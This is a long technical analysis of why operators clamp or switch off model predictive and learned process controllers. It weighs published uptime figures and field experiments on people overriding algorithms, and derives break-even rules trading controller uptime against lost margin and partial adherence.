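Clamping means setting a variable's limits so close together that the controller can hardly move it, and its cost doesn't appear in the uptime figure. On the earlier column, a well-tuned MPC raises the average feed from 96 to 98 tonnes an hour and earns $80,000 a year. If operators cap the feed at 96.5 tonnes, the controller earns at most $20,000 with an uptime of 100%. An unclamped controller that runs only 60% of the time earns $48,000.

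### How clamping builds up

In *Switching off*, Boder, a control consultant with 39 years in industry, describes a refinery that called him in to look at a large optimization scheme. It covered a fluidized catalytic cracker, which breaks heavy oil into lighter products such as gasoline, and several of the distillation columns that separate those products. Operators had switched the optimizer off and left it off for quite a while. Boder found that nearly all the basic controllers were at their limits, so the optimizer had nothing left to adjust. Over time, the operators had clamped most of the flows, temperatures and pressures it could move, and had tightened many of the limits on what it had to control, such as product analyses and the pressure differences that indicate flooding. Boder calls this the most common problem he has seen with multivariable controllers.

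A controller can lose most of its range through a series of small changes that are each reasonable. After an upset, an operator narrows the range of one valve a little, and nobody widens it again. If each upset removes a tenth of the remaining range, the controller has about a tenth of its original range after 22 upsets. Operators may then conclude that the controller does nothing useful and switch it off, without realizing that their own limits caused the problem.

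Clamping can also make a controller harder to recognize. David Shook explains in *Best practices improve control system performance* (Oil & Gas Journal, 2006) that a manipulated variable at its limit effectively drops out of the calculation, which changes how strongly the controller acts on the plant and can change its behaviour significantly. If an operator clamps the steam valve on a column, the controller may compensate by using reflux in an unfamiliar way, and the operator may then clamp the reflux too.

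When operators clamp a variable, they in effect impose the hard band described earlier as an imitation constraint, but on one variable at a time and without estimating the performance loss. An "unrestricted" learned controller may therefore be tightly restricted within a year of installation. A plant comparing it with a recognizable controller should record the limits placed on each one as well as the hours it runs.

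According to Boder, most plants let operators change limits freely and drop variables that aren't critical, while a few lock the limits so that operators can only switch the controller on or off and change a handful of essential ones. Locking prevents gradual clamping and forces engineers to deal with a problem because the controller is visibly off, but it also stops good operators from thinking about which limits matter. Introducing locking could lower a site's uptime but raise its profit.

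### The published uptime figures

Most of the available figures come from the 2006 article by Shook, then chief technical officer of Matrikon, which sold software for monitoring controllers. He reports an average uptime of 86% from a survey cited by Shell and 77% from a study of ethylene plants by Solomon, a benchmarking firm. He credits both figures to a 2002 magazine article, so they describe controllers that ran in 2002 or earlier. He doesn't define uptime for either figure, and the choice of denominator alone could account for the nine-point gap.

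Shook also writes that MPC and plant-wide optimizers commonly deliver only half of their original value within three years, and that within five years a plant often starts a project closely resembling the first one. This comes from a 2003 conference paper. He then divides MPC applications into four paths:

| Share of applications | Support and monitoring | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | Not stated | Fail within months of commissioning |
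| 40% | Inadequate support, no monitoring | Fail within about three years |
| 25% | Good support, no monitoring | Continue with reduced benefits |
| 10% | Adequate support, online monitoring | Deliver increased benefits |

He gives no source for these shares and doesn't say how many applications they cover. Benefits grow only on the path that includes the kind of product his company sold. Matrikon employees also wrote the 2008 article. Their experience may well be real, since the company had supported many controllers, but a vendor of diagnostic software probably sees a disproportionate number of plants with problems.

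The uptime averages are hard to reconcile with the four paths. If 65% of applications failed within three years and stayed off, the average uptime of older controllers could not exceed 35%. Perhaps plants revived many of them, since Shook mentions controllers that are shut down and recommissioned several times. The surveys may also have left out abandoned controllers. Or "fail" may mean that a controller stays on but no longer earns what its designers promised, as happens with clamping.

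*Plan ahead for APC maintenance* (Control Global, 2020), by Stephen Mayo, R. Russell Rhinehart and Sundararajan Madihally, reports that about 65% of projects are turned off in their second and third years where nobody maintains the models regularly. This newer figure seems to come partly from Shook, whose article is one of its three sources, along with a 2008 report by a consultancy and a private communication. It equals the sum of his 25% and 40%, although he wrote that the first group fails within months. Mayo and his co-authors estimate that fixing the problem would be worth $56 billion a year to the chemical industry. They multiply sales of $4 trillion by an assumed 35% of capacity that lacks working advanced control and an assumed 4% gain in production.

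McKinsey's *The potential of advanced process controls in energy and materials* gives an even lower figure, with less than 10% of installed controllers "activated or optimized" in some cases. McKinsey doesn't say how many cases or how it counted, and a controller that is on but hasn't been retuned might fall outside the 10%. It treats utilization below 80% as a warning sign, and the ethylene plants in the Solomon study would have averaged less than that. McKinsey sells the kind of improvement program that the article recommends.

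According to all these sources, controllers lose value when nobody maintains them, but none of the sources is a sound basis for estimating how much of the time controllers are left running. For a particular plant, a better source is its own control system, which usually records when each controller was on.

### How long learned controllers stay on

A short search found no uptime surveys published from 2020 to 2026 for MPC or for learned controllers in cooling, cement, refining or water. A few individual reports give some idea. The learned policy at Yokkaichi has been in routine use for more than four years, but its owners and Yokogawa haven't published the share of hours it was on.

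*Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) reports tests of a learned controller on the chillers of a university campus and of a building with shops, apartments and a clinic. DeepMind and Google developed the controller with Trane, which makes building controls. Compared with Trane's existing rules, the controller saved about 9% of energy on the campus and 13% in the other building. It took over only after someone on site turned a switch. Control went back to the rules if the plant broke a limit, if the program failed to produce an action, or if staff were uncomfortable with its recommendations.

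Uptime in this experiment wouldn't be a good measure of acceptance, because the learned controller and the rules alternated by day. A count of how often staff took back control out of discomfort would be far more useful. Luo and colleagues had the controller minimize energy use over a fixed period ahead, partly because facility managers find that easier to understand than discounted future rewards. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes the evidence from commercial cooling as two live experiments rather than a broad, lasting rollout.

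Mulayim and colleagues lost seven of 32 days in the Indiana house to technical failures alone, leaving an uptime of roughly 78%, close to the figure for ethylene plants. Their MPC took about 190 days of a doctoral student's time, and 40 of those days, including about ten for maintenance, would be needed again in the next house.

The longest record comes from indoor farms. Vakhnovskyi (2026), in *IOGRUCloud*, describes a climate controller that his company, IOGRU, has installed at more than 30 commercial sites since 2017. It has four levels of autonomy:

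1. It raises alerts about unusual readings and changes nothing.
2. It recommends corrections, each with a confidence score. Growers can accept or dismiss a recommendation, schedule it for later or ask for an explanation.
3. It makes changes itself within bounds that the growers set, such as 2 °C either side of the planned temperature and 5 points either side of the planned humidity.
4. It optimizes the whole operation, but only after at least three complete growing cycles with documented results.

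According to Vakhnovskyi, sites that went straight to autonomous control had more manual overrides than sites that moved up gradually. This is a company's comparison of its own customers, and the sites that skipped the gradual steps may have differed in other ways. But the result is consistent with the gradual handover at Yokkaichi. The third level resembles clamping, except that growers and engineers agree on the limits beforehand and log every change.

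An article in PTQ (2025), a refining trade magazine, suggests that operators can learn and even adopt an unfamiliar style of control. Employees of the refiner Big West Oil and of Imubit, which supplied the refinery's learned optimizers, wrote the article. According to their account, operators were used to changing one setting of a distillation column in a step and then taking a new sample. They noticed that the optimizer got better results from small, continuous adjustments to several settings at once, and the idea spread to control desks that didn't have an optimizer yet. During commissioning, operators had hands-on training in setting limits and interpreting the controller's adjustments. The refinery later used the optimizer's models as a training simulator in which operators competed for the best economic result.

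### Why operators switch controllers off

The table lists the reasons that Boder, the two Oil & Gas Journal articles and McKinsey give. The last column is a judgment about whether a more recognizable policy could help.

| Reason | Example on a distillation column | Could a recognizable policy help? |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty sensor, analyser or valve | A drifting purity analyser makes the controller cut steam too far | No, though operators may spot the fault sooner |
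| Outdated model | A fouled heat exchanger makes temperatures respond more weakly than the model predicts | Very little |
| Missing limit | The controller relieves one limit by pushing a pump that isn't in its model | Very little, though operators may see what is missing |
| Changed economics | The controller still maximizes feed after demand has fallen | Very little |
| Too many variables | One variable misbehaves and the operator switches everything off | Partly, if the policy is small or divides into separate parts |
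| Missed training | An operator returns from leave after the controller started up | Partly, because there is less to learn |
| Moves that operators don't understand | The controller lowers reflux for no visible reason | Yes |
| More work for operators | The controller needs constant attention | Only if the attention goes into working out what it is doing |
| Preference for manual control | The operator enjoys running the column | Hardly |

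These sources don't report how often each reason applies, so the share of lost hours caused by moves that puzzle operators is unknown. But Shook writes that operators will quickly adjust or shut off a controller that pushes against limits they find illogical or do not understand. This matches the experience of Forbes and colleagues.

Operators can distrust a controller for several reasons, so asking whether they trust it doesn't explain why they turn it off. At a North American pulp and paper mill described by McKinsey, most operators had little faith in the critical controllers and ran the mill by hand. Their distrust was justified, because some controllers had never been set up properly and nobody had ever calibrated certain critical sensors. A control policy that was easier to understand would still have relied on bad measurements. After 12 weeks of calibration, retuning and operator training,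 the mill had raised throughput by 15% and earnings by $21 million. The program changed several things at once, so nobody can tell how much of the gain came from operators leaving the controllers on.

A recognizable controller might even run less of the time than an opaque one on a badly maintained plant. An operator who knows what the controller should do next will notice sooner when a bad reading makes it act wrongly, and will switch it off. This benefits the plant, but a manager who watches only uptime would see a decline.

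The published averages roughly limit how much uptime recognizability could add. At 86% uptime, a controller is off 14% of the time. If a third of that time was lost because operators didn't understand the controller's moves (an assumption, since nobody has measured it), a perfectly recognizable controller would add less than 5 points of uptime. At the ethylene plants' 77%, it would add less than 8. Effective utilization could rise much more, because a controller that is always on can still have most of its variables clamped.

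### When people override algorithms in other workplaces

The best experiments on whether people follow algorithms took place in warehouses, shops and laboratories. None of them involved a plant.

Alibaba, the Chinese online retailer, uses an algorithm to tell warehouse workers which box to use for each order. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Predicting human discretion to adjust algorithmic prescription*, found that workers departed from these instructions for 5.8% of packages, which lengthened packing times. They usually chose a larger box. The researchers trained a model to predict which packages workers would probably pack differently, and their new algorithm adjusted the instructions for those packages in advance.

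They then assigned orders at random to the new or the old algorithm. According to the Kellogg School's summary of the paper, the experiment covered 757 workers and 782,360 packages over two weeks in 2018. Among the packages the model had singled out, the share that workers moved to a larger box fell from 29.5% to 23.8%, a relative drop of 19.3%. (The Kellogg summary has 30.1% and 24.5%.) Average packing time for these packages fell by 4.5%.

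The experiment shows that people follow advice more often when it is closer to what they would have done themselves. It doesn't show that understanding advice makes people more likely to follow it, because the new algorithm offered no explanation and was no simpler. The closest counterpart to this adjustment in a plant is an imitation constraint. Workers still overruled nearly a quarter of the adjusted instructions.

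Sun and colleagues divide workers' departures from the algorithm's instructions into two types. In an information deviation, the worker has information that the algorithm lacks, such as that a coat can be folded to fit a smaller box. In a complexity deviation, the worker can't or doesn't want to carry out the instruction exactly, perhaps because fitting everything into a tight box is hard work. Control rooms probably have both. An operator who knows something that the sensors miss has good reason to overrule the controller, and a recognizable policy shouldn't prevent that.

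People can override software often even when their overrides make results worse. *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power* (Kesavan and Kushwaha, 2020) describes a retailer of replacement car parts whose software recommended which products to remove from which stores. The retailer followed the software in a random 15% of the stores and let its merchants decide for the rest. The merchants' overrides reduced profitability by 5.77% on average. *The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice* (Grand-Clément and Pauphilet, 2022) reports that the merchants overrode 71.24% of the recommendations.

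The merchants' overrides raised profitability for products whose sales were still growing and lowered it for mature and declining ones. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet think the merchants' knowledge is worth more where the software has little sales history to learn from. If the same is true of plants, operators would lose money by intervening in normal operation and would add the most value in conditions that the training records or simulator barely covered, so a controller uptime of 100% would be too high.

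Experiments at Zalando, an online fashion retailer, support restricting human overrides selectively. Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues found that people who changed the prices set by an algorithm could worsen the firm's results, and that it was desirable to prevent changes for products where the algorithm was likely to do particularly well. In a plant, this would mean locking the controller's limits during normal operation and letting operators change them during upsets.

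Two laboratory results, both described by Grand-Clément and Pauphilet, concern features that a plant could copy. In an experiment by Dietvorst and colleagues (2018), people were less reluctant to use an algorithm when they had some control over its output. If this carries over to control rooms, operators who lose the ability to set limits could switch the controller off more often, which is an argument against locking. Bastani and colleagues (2021) assumed that people are more likely to follow advice that changes their current practice only a little. They used reinforcement learning to find the most useful small changes, which they call tips, and confirmed the value of the tips in a controlled experiment.

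Grand-Clément and Pauphilet add that research on simple or interpretable policies tends to assume that people will follow them perfectly. The car-parts merchants were far from perfect adherence, and Alibaba's workers fell well short of it on the packages the model had singled out.

A theoretical study by de Véricourt and Gurkan (2023) suggests why distrust can persist. If people can see whether a machine's advice works only by following it, someone who keeps overruling the machine may never learn that it was right. In a control room, an operator who switches off the controller at the first odd move never sees whether the column would have settled. Replaying the event in a simulator, as Big West's operators could, would show this.

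### What the experiments imply for a plant

Switching off a controller affects the plant until somebody switches it on again, whereas rejecting a packing instruction affects one package. According to Forbes and colleagues, the controller may stay off until the next shift. Suppose a controller makes 20 puzzling moves a week, and after one in ten of them an operator switches it off for eight hours. The controller is then off for 16 of the week's 168 hours, and uptime is 90.5%. If operators switched it off 19.3% less often, matching the drop in packers' rejections, uptime would rise only to 92.3%. Persuading operators to switch it back on after two hours would raise uptime to 97.6%.

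A search found no study in which researchers varied how recognizable a plant controller was and recorded how long operators left it on. Researchers could test this by keeping the same policy and changing only what operators see and practise. Some control rooms would get the usual tables of numbers, and others would get a display like the one Guerlain and colleagues designed, along with simulator sessions. Any difference in uptime would then come from recognizability alone. Researchers could also compare an unrestricted policy with a restricted one. That comparison is closer to the decision engineers face, but it would mix the effect of recognizability with the effect of performance differences.

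The control system should log every change to the limits, and operators should pick a reason from a short list whenever they switch the controller off. Otherwise, a week when the controller was off because of a broken analyser would look as though operators distrusted it.

One plant would be too small for the study. If weekly uptime varies with a standard deviation of 15 points and the weeks are independent, then by the earlier trial-length formula, detecting a difference of 10 points takes about 35 weeks on each version, and detecting 5 points takes about 141. Each control room should also stay with a single version, because operators who have learned to read the recognizable one would apply that knowledge to the other. An owner of 100 similar chiller plants could give each version to half of them and collect 141 weeks of data for each version in three weeks. The study should still run for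 much longer, because the Yokkaichi operators needed months to get used to their policy.

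## When higher uptime repays a lower margin

A restricted controller usually saves less in each hour than an unrestricted one, but it may save more in a year if operators leave it on for longer. Let *G* be the unrestricted controller's average gain over the fallback for each hour it runs. The restricted controller then gains *r* × *G* an hour, where *r* is the share of margin kept. When either controller is off, the fallback runs the plant and the gain is zero. Over all available hours, the average gains are

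unrestricted: U_unrestricted × G

restricted: U_restricted × r × G

where U is each controller's uptime. *G* cancels, so the restricted controller wins when

U_restricted × r > U_unrestricted

Uptime can't exceed 100%, so the restricted controller can earn more overall only if *r* is larger than the unrestricted controller's uptime. A restricted controller that keeps 80% of the margin earns less than an unrestricted one that runs 85% of the time, even if operators never turn the restricted one off.

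### An illustration with real numbers

Nobody seems to have measured *r* and both uptimes on the same plant, so the illustration below combines unrelated studies and describes no real site. *r* comes from the wind farm policies of Bruninx and colleagues, with the price rule as the fallback. The 77% and 86% uptimes come from the two surveys of model predictive controllers in the 2006 Oil & Gas Journal article, and the 60% in the first row is an assumption.

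| Uptime of the neural policy | Uptime the full additive model needs (r = 0.88) | Uptime the weighted expert model needs (r = 0.71) |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 68% | 85% |
| 77% | 87% | 109% (impossible) |
| 86% | 98% | 122% (impossible) |

At 77% uptime, with the price rule in charge the rest of the time, the neural policy would cost 0.77 × 0.21 + 0.23 × 1.47 = €0.50 per installed megawatt per quarter-hour. When always on, the full additive model costs €0.36 and the expert model costs €0.58, so no increase in uptime can make up for the expert model's lower margin.

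The full additive model needs about 10 more points of uptime than the neural policy to make up for its lower margin, so it must recover 45% of the hours when the neural policy is off. If a third of those hours were lost because operators didn't understand the controller, as in the earlier estimate, even a perfectly recognizable controller would reach only about 85% uptime, just short of breaking even.

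Choosing the wrong fallback would reverse the conclusion about the expert model. Measured against no control, its *r* is 0.88 instead of 0.71, and it appears to break even at 88% uptime. That calculation assumes the farm loses €3.22 for each quarter-hour the neural policy is off, but a farm that already uses the price rule would lose only €1.47. The 88% figure would be correct for a farm that did nothing when its controller was off.

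### Operators don't switch off at random

The break-even rule multiplies an average uptime by an average gain, which is valid only if the hours when the controller is off resemble the hours when it is on. If *u* is 1 in an hour when the controller is on and 0 when it is off, and *g* is what it would gain in that hour, the exact formula is

average gain = U × G + cov(u, g)

The covariance is negative if operators tend to switch the controller off when it would have gained most, and positive if they switch it off when it would have done harm.

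An invented column spends 90% of its hours in calm operation and 10% in disturbances. Operators leave the unrestricted controller on for 85% of the calm hours but only 5% of the disturbed ones, for an uptime of 77%. The restricted controller has an *r* of 0.88 in all conditions, so its gains and losses are always 88% of the unrestricted controller's. Operators also leave it on for 85% of the calm hours, but they trust it enough to keep it on through every disturbance, so its uptime is 86.5%. By the break-even rule, which requires 87.5%, it falls just short.

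| | Controller helps most in disturbances | Controller does harm in disturbances |
|---|---|---|
| Gain in a calm hour | $10 | $10 |
| Gain in a disturbed hour | $30 | −$30 |
| Unrestricted controller, average per hour by the rule | $9.24 | $4.62 |
| Unrestricted controller, actual average per hour | $7.80 | $7.50 |
| Restricted controller, actual average per hour | $9.37 | $4.09 |

The restricted version is clearly better if the controller helps in disturbances, because the extra hours it runs are the most valuable ones. If the controller does harm in disturbances, operators were right to switch it off, and making them comfortable enough to leave it on costs the plant $3.41 an hour.

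Either case can occur, depending on the disturbance. An ordinary change in feed lies within the conditions that a controller's model or training covers, and a fast automatic response is very useful there. *Large reasoning models for abnormal situation management in safety-critical industrial processes* (2026) notes that model predictive control (MPC) reliably respects limits only while its process model remains valid. Degraded equipment, faulty sensors and disturbances outside the plant's design can all take the process outside the model's valid range, and operators then have to take over. Hebert quotes a similar view, that MPC is not designed for abnormal situations.

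No published data seem to show how closely switch-offs follow disturbances, but a plant could find out from its own records. An engineer would label each hour as calm, disturbed but within the controller's range, or abnormal, and calculate the uptime for each category. A simulator can estimate the gain from the controller in calm and ordinary disturbed hours, but it is a poor guide to abnormal hours because whatever makes them abnormal is probably missing from the simulator.

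The value of *r* can also differ between calm hours and disturbances. A smoothness penalty probably reduces performance most after sudden changes, so a controller that keeps 88% of the gain on average might keep only half of it in a disturbance. If the restricted version kept half the gain in disturbances and 88% in calm hours, it would earn $8.23 an hour in the column where the controller helps, still more than the unrestricted version's $7.80.

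### The cost of switching

Handing the plant from one controller to another can disturb it. Suppose an operator is holding a steam valve at 48% when a learned policy takes over and immediately sets it to 56%, although nothing in the column has changed. Engineers prevent such jumps with bumpless transfer, in which the incoming controller starts from the present valve position. A report on MPC for steam temperature from EPRI, the research institute of the US electric power industry, listed smooth takeover from PID control as not yet verified, although the controller had performed satisfactorily in preliminary simulations.

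If each switch-off and return costs *S*, and there are *n* of them per available hour, the restricted controller wins when

U_restricted × r + (n_unrestricted − n_restricted) × S/G > U_unrestricted

In the earlier example with 20 puzzling moves a week, operators switched the controller off twice a week for eight hours each time, so its uptime was 90.5%. If each interruption also loses two hours' worth of normal gain, the week loses another 2.4% of its possible gain. A restricted controller that operators never switched off would then break even at an *r* of 0.88 instead of 0.90. These extra losses help the case for the restricted controller only a little here, but they would matter more on a plant that takes a day to settle.

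The loss also depends on whether operators can switch off part of a controller. According to an article in Control Global, older advanced control handled each disturbance at its own level of a hierarchy, while MPC puts everything into one large controller that is either on or off and does not degrade gracefully. An operator who switches MPC off because of one reflux move may therefore lose the steam savings as well. A restricted policy that divides into separate parts could keep most of its gain when an operator switches one part off.

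### When operators clamp instead of switching off

Uptime doesn't register clamping. Where the plant logs the limits that operators set, the engineer can add effective utilization *E* to the rule:

U_restricted × E_restricted × r > U_unrestricted × E_unrestricted

The controller on the invented column was on for 96% of the day, but operators had clamped so much that *E* was 50%, so the product is 0.48. A restricted controller with the same uptime, no clamps and an *r* of 0.71 would score 0.68. It could not have won on uptime alone, because its *r* of 0.71 is less than the first controller's uptime of 0.96.

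A controller that fails the simple rule can therefore pass once *E* is included. If operators had clamped the neural wind farm policy so that it kept 80% of its freedom during its 77% uptime, the expert model would break even at 87% uptime instead of 109%.

The product is accurate only if the gains from different variables are additive and the weights in *E* reflect how much each variable contributes to the gain. On the column with a feed limit, capping the feed at 96.5 tonnes an hour removed three quarters of the gain, although the controller could still move the feed below the cap. Rerunning both controllers in the simulator with the logged limits is better because it gives the clamped gain directly, without weights.

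### Advice that operators follow only sometimes

The break-even rule applies to a controller that is either in charge or off. Many systems only recommend moves, and operators accept some and reject others. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet model this case. The algorithm has a recommended policy, and the person has a baseline policy, which is what they would do without advice. The adherence level θ, between 0 and 1, is how often the person follows the recommendation. What actually happens is a mixture:

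effective policy = θ × recommended + (1 − θ) × baseline

A mixture of the recommended policy and the baseline can perform worse than either one. The smallest example in the paper has five states and starts in state 1. State 2 gives a reward of 0.1 once, state 4 gives a reward of 1 at every step forever, and the other states give none. Each step's reward counts half as much as the previous step's.

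From state 1, the person habitually goes to state 3 and then state 4. The algorithm recommends state 2 and then state 4, which collects the extra 0.1. But each policy makes a bad choice in the state it never reaches when followed alone. The person would go from state 2 to state 5, and the algorithm recommends going from state 3 to state 5. If the person follows each recommendation with probability one half, all four routes are equally likely.

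| Choice in state 1 | Next choice | Route | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows advice | Follows advice | 1, 2, 4 | 0.55 |
| Follows advice | Uses habit | 1, 2, 5 | 0.05 |
| Uses habit | Follows advice | 1, 3, 5 | 0.00 |
| Uses habit | Uses habit | 1, 3, 4 | 0.50 |

The average return is 0.275, about half of the 0.5 the person earns without advice. At any other adherence level θ, the average return is 0.5 + θ(θ − 0.95). At 90% adherence it is 0.455, still below 0.5. The advice helps only if the person follows it more than 95% of the time.

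The loss grows when future rewards count for more. If each step counts 99% as much as the one before, the baseline earns 98.0, advice followed every time earns 98.1, and advice followed 90% of the time earns 80.5. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet prove that, at any adherence level strictly between 0 and 1, advice that would be optimal if always followed can do worse than the baseline by an arbitrarily large amount.

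A column could have a version of this problem if a learned controller runs it very close to flooding, which is profitable as long as something cuts the feed quickly when the pressure difference rises. Operators have never run the column this close to flooding, and if one of them switches the controller off there, the fallback takes over in a state it was never designed to handle. The break-even rule omits the resulting loss because it assumes the fallback performs as usual from the first hour after a switch-off. An imitation constraint should reduce this loss by keeping the column in conditions that operators know, a benefit separate from any increase in uptime.

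A mixture of the two policies can also outperform both. If state 5 gives a reward of 2 at every step instead of nothing, following half of the advice yields 0.775, compared with 0.55 for the recommended policy and 0.50 for habit. This can happen only when neither policy is optimal, for example when the operator and the algorithm each handle some situations better than the other.

### Why the best advice depends on adherence

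In the version where state 5 gives no reward, we can find the best advice by working backwards. State 3 is worth 1 if the advice there is corrected to recommend state 4. State 2 is worth 0.1 + θ, because only a person who follows the next recommendation reaches state 4 from there. Recommending state 2 is therefore right only if θ is above 0.9. For lower values, the best advice is to carry on as usual.

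Grand-Clément and Pauphilet prove that if the algorithm adjusts its advice to θ in this way, the return never falls as θ rises. This is because the algorithm can reproduce any result available at lower adherence by sometimes recommending the person's own habit. Adjusted advice also never does worse than the baseline. Neither guarantee holds for advice computed on the assumption that people always follow it.

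The best advice stays constant over a range of adherence levels θ and then changes at a threshold. Above some threshold, it is the same as for perfect adherence. How much is lost to partial adherence depends heavily on how good the person's own habit is. In a simulated maintenance problem, a person decided at each step whether to repair a wearing machine or wait. If the person's habit was never to repair, this upper threshold was 0.88, and below it, advice that assumed perfect adherence lost up to 13.3% of the best achievable return. If the habit was to repair a broken machine, the loss was no more than about 0.5% when θ was above 0.35 and 4% when it was below.

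The model lets the person decide afresh at every step, whereas in most control rooms an operator who switches a controller off usually leaves it off for hours. If the person in the five-state example decided once, at the start, whether to follow all of the advice or none of it, the average return at θ = 0.5 would be 0.525 instead of 0.275, because no route would mix the two policies. The break-even rule corresponds to this all-or-nothing choice. A real plant lies somewhere between deciding at every step and deciding once, and the number of handovers indicates roughly where it falls.

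The simple rule fits the wind farm better than it would fit a column. Each quarter-hour at the wind farm is a separate episode, so if operators switched controllers only at the end of a quarter-hour, the policy's earlier actions would have very little effect on the fallback.

### Estimating adherence during operation

Grand-Clément and Pauphilet assume in their basic model that θ is known. Faros, Dave and Malikopoulos (2023), in *A Q-learning Approach for Adherence-Aware Recommendations*, estimate it while the system runs. Q-learning is a form of reinforcement learning that keeps a table of the estimated return from each action in each state and corrects the table after every step. Their version also keeps a running count of how often the person follows the advice:

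new θ = (old θ × n + Y) / (n + 1)

where *n* is the number of decisions so far and *Y* is 1 if the person followed the latest recommendation and 0 otherwise. If a person has followed 14 of 20 recommendations and then follows the next, the estimate rises from 0.70 to 0.714. When the algorithm updates its table, it values the next state as a mixture, with weight θ on its own best action there and weight 1 − θ on the person's usual one.

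The paper proves that the table converges to the optimal values under standard conditions. In simulations of stock ordering and machine repair, the method earned more than both ordinary Q-learning and the baseline when θ was 0.7, but it was only slightly better than the baseline when θ was below 0.5. The method was not tested with people.

The method requires an operator whose habits are known and who always does the same thing in the same state. Control rooms rarely meet this requirement, because shifts differ and valves can be set to any position. If the advice is to open a valve to 54%, and an operator who usually opens it to 50% chooses 52%, it isn't clear whether they followed the advice. When the advice matches the habit, the choice provides no information about adherence, so an engineer should count only decisions where the two clearly differ.

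The running average also adapts slowly. Suppose operators follow 70% of 1,000 recommendations and then, after training, begin to follow 90%. After another 100 decisions, the estimate is only 72%. Giving more weight to recent decisions would make the estimate adapt faster but also make it noisier.

### Letting recognizability change adherence

In the basic model, the adherence rate θ is a fixed property of the person, so the model can't represent the claim that a recognizable policy raises adherence. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet discuss several extensions. In one, adherence differs between states, for example if people follow less advice in critical conditions. In another, it depends on the action, so that people are more likely to follow a recommendation close to their habit. Both are as easy to solve as the basic model. If θ is known only to lie within a range, the safest advice is whatever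 is best for the lowest value in that range.

They are more doubtful about making θ depend on the whole recommended policy, which they expect to be intractable for complex problems. They also warn that a wrong theory of why people reject advice would produce wrong advice. But an engineer who is choosing among a few finished controllers doesn't need to solve the general problem. It is enough to estimate θ for each candidate π and pick the one with the highest

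R( θ(π) × π + (1 − θ(π)) × baseline )

where R is the return. The estimate could come from the prediction test suggested earlier for the column's operators. If *k* is the share of correct predictions, a simple assumption is

θ(π) = θ₀ + b (k(π) − k₀), up to a maximum of 1

where θ₀ and k₀ are the values for the unrestricted controller and *b* is how many points of adherence each point of predictability adds. Suppose operators predict 50% of the neural wind farm policy's moves, 65% of the full additive model's and 85% of the expert model's, and that θ₀ is 77%. These percentages are invented, and for simplicity the gains below are θ times each policy's gain over the price rule.

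| Policy | Gain if always followed (€) | Gain with b = 0.5 (€) | Gain with b = 1 (€) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural | 1.26 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Additive, full | 1.11 | 0.94 | 1.02 |
| Additive, expert, value-weighted | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.89 |

The full additive model outperforms the neural policy once *b* is above about 0.7. Recognizability therefore has to raise adherence strongly for the additive model to come out ahead, and nobody has measured *b* in a control room.

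Adherence may also build up or wear away with experience. *Optimizing Digital Therapeutic Interventions* (2026), which concerns digital health treatments, gives each patient an engagement state that changes over time. Too many recommendations can lower it, and following them can lower it through fatigue or raise it through growing confidence. *Personalized and Trust-Aware Health Recommendation Policies for a Construction Workplace* (2026) assumes that workers are more likely to comply the more they trust the system. For a plant, one could assume that each understandable move closes a fraction *a* of the gap between θ and 1, while each puzzling move removes a fraction *c* of θ. If a share *p* of moves is puzzling, θ settles on average at

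θ = a(1 − p) / (a(1 − p) + cp)

With *a* = 0.02 and *c* = 0.1, adherence settles at 64% for a controller that puzzles operators with 10% of its moves, and at 91% for one that puzzles them with 2%. The more recognizable controller would then come out ahead if it kept more than 71% of the other's margin. Both constants are guesses, but a plant could fit them to its override log. The formula also implies that a short trial can mislead, since adherence may still be rising or falling when the trial ends.

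### Checks before accepting that uptime repaid the loss

1. Start with the trial result that counts every day under its assigned controller. If the trial was large enough, this result includes switching costs, clamping and disturbances without any need for the break-even rule.
2. Measure *r* against whatever really runs when the controller is off, and use the same definition of available hours for both uptimes.
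3. Carry the uncertainty in *r* through the rule. In the earlier invented plant with 392 days on each controller, the interval for *r* was 0.68 to 0.94. With an unrestricted uptime of 77%, the uptime needed to break even lies anywhere between 82% and 113%.
4. Find out which hours the restricted controller gained. Extra hours in ordinary disturbances may be worth more than average, and extra hours with a faulty analyser may be worth less than nothing.
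5. Compare the limits that operators placed on each controller, and count the handovers.
6. Look for other causes of the higher uptime. If the plant repaired its sensors or trained its operators when it installed the restricted controller, those changes may have raised uptime by themselves.
7. Check whether the unrestricted controller could have reached a higher uptime by cheaper means. Boder describes the best operator training as a day away from the shift rota with a process simulator. If such training and a better display raised the neural wind farm policy from 77% to 85%, the full additive model would need an uptime of 96% to 97% to break even, instead of 87%.
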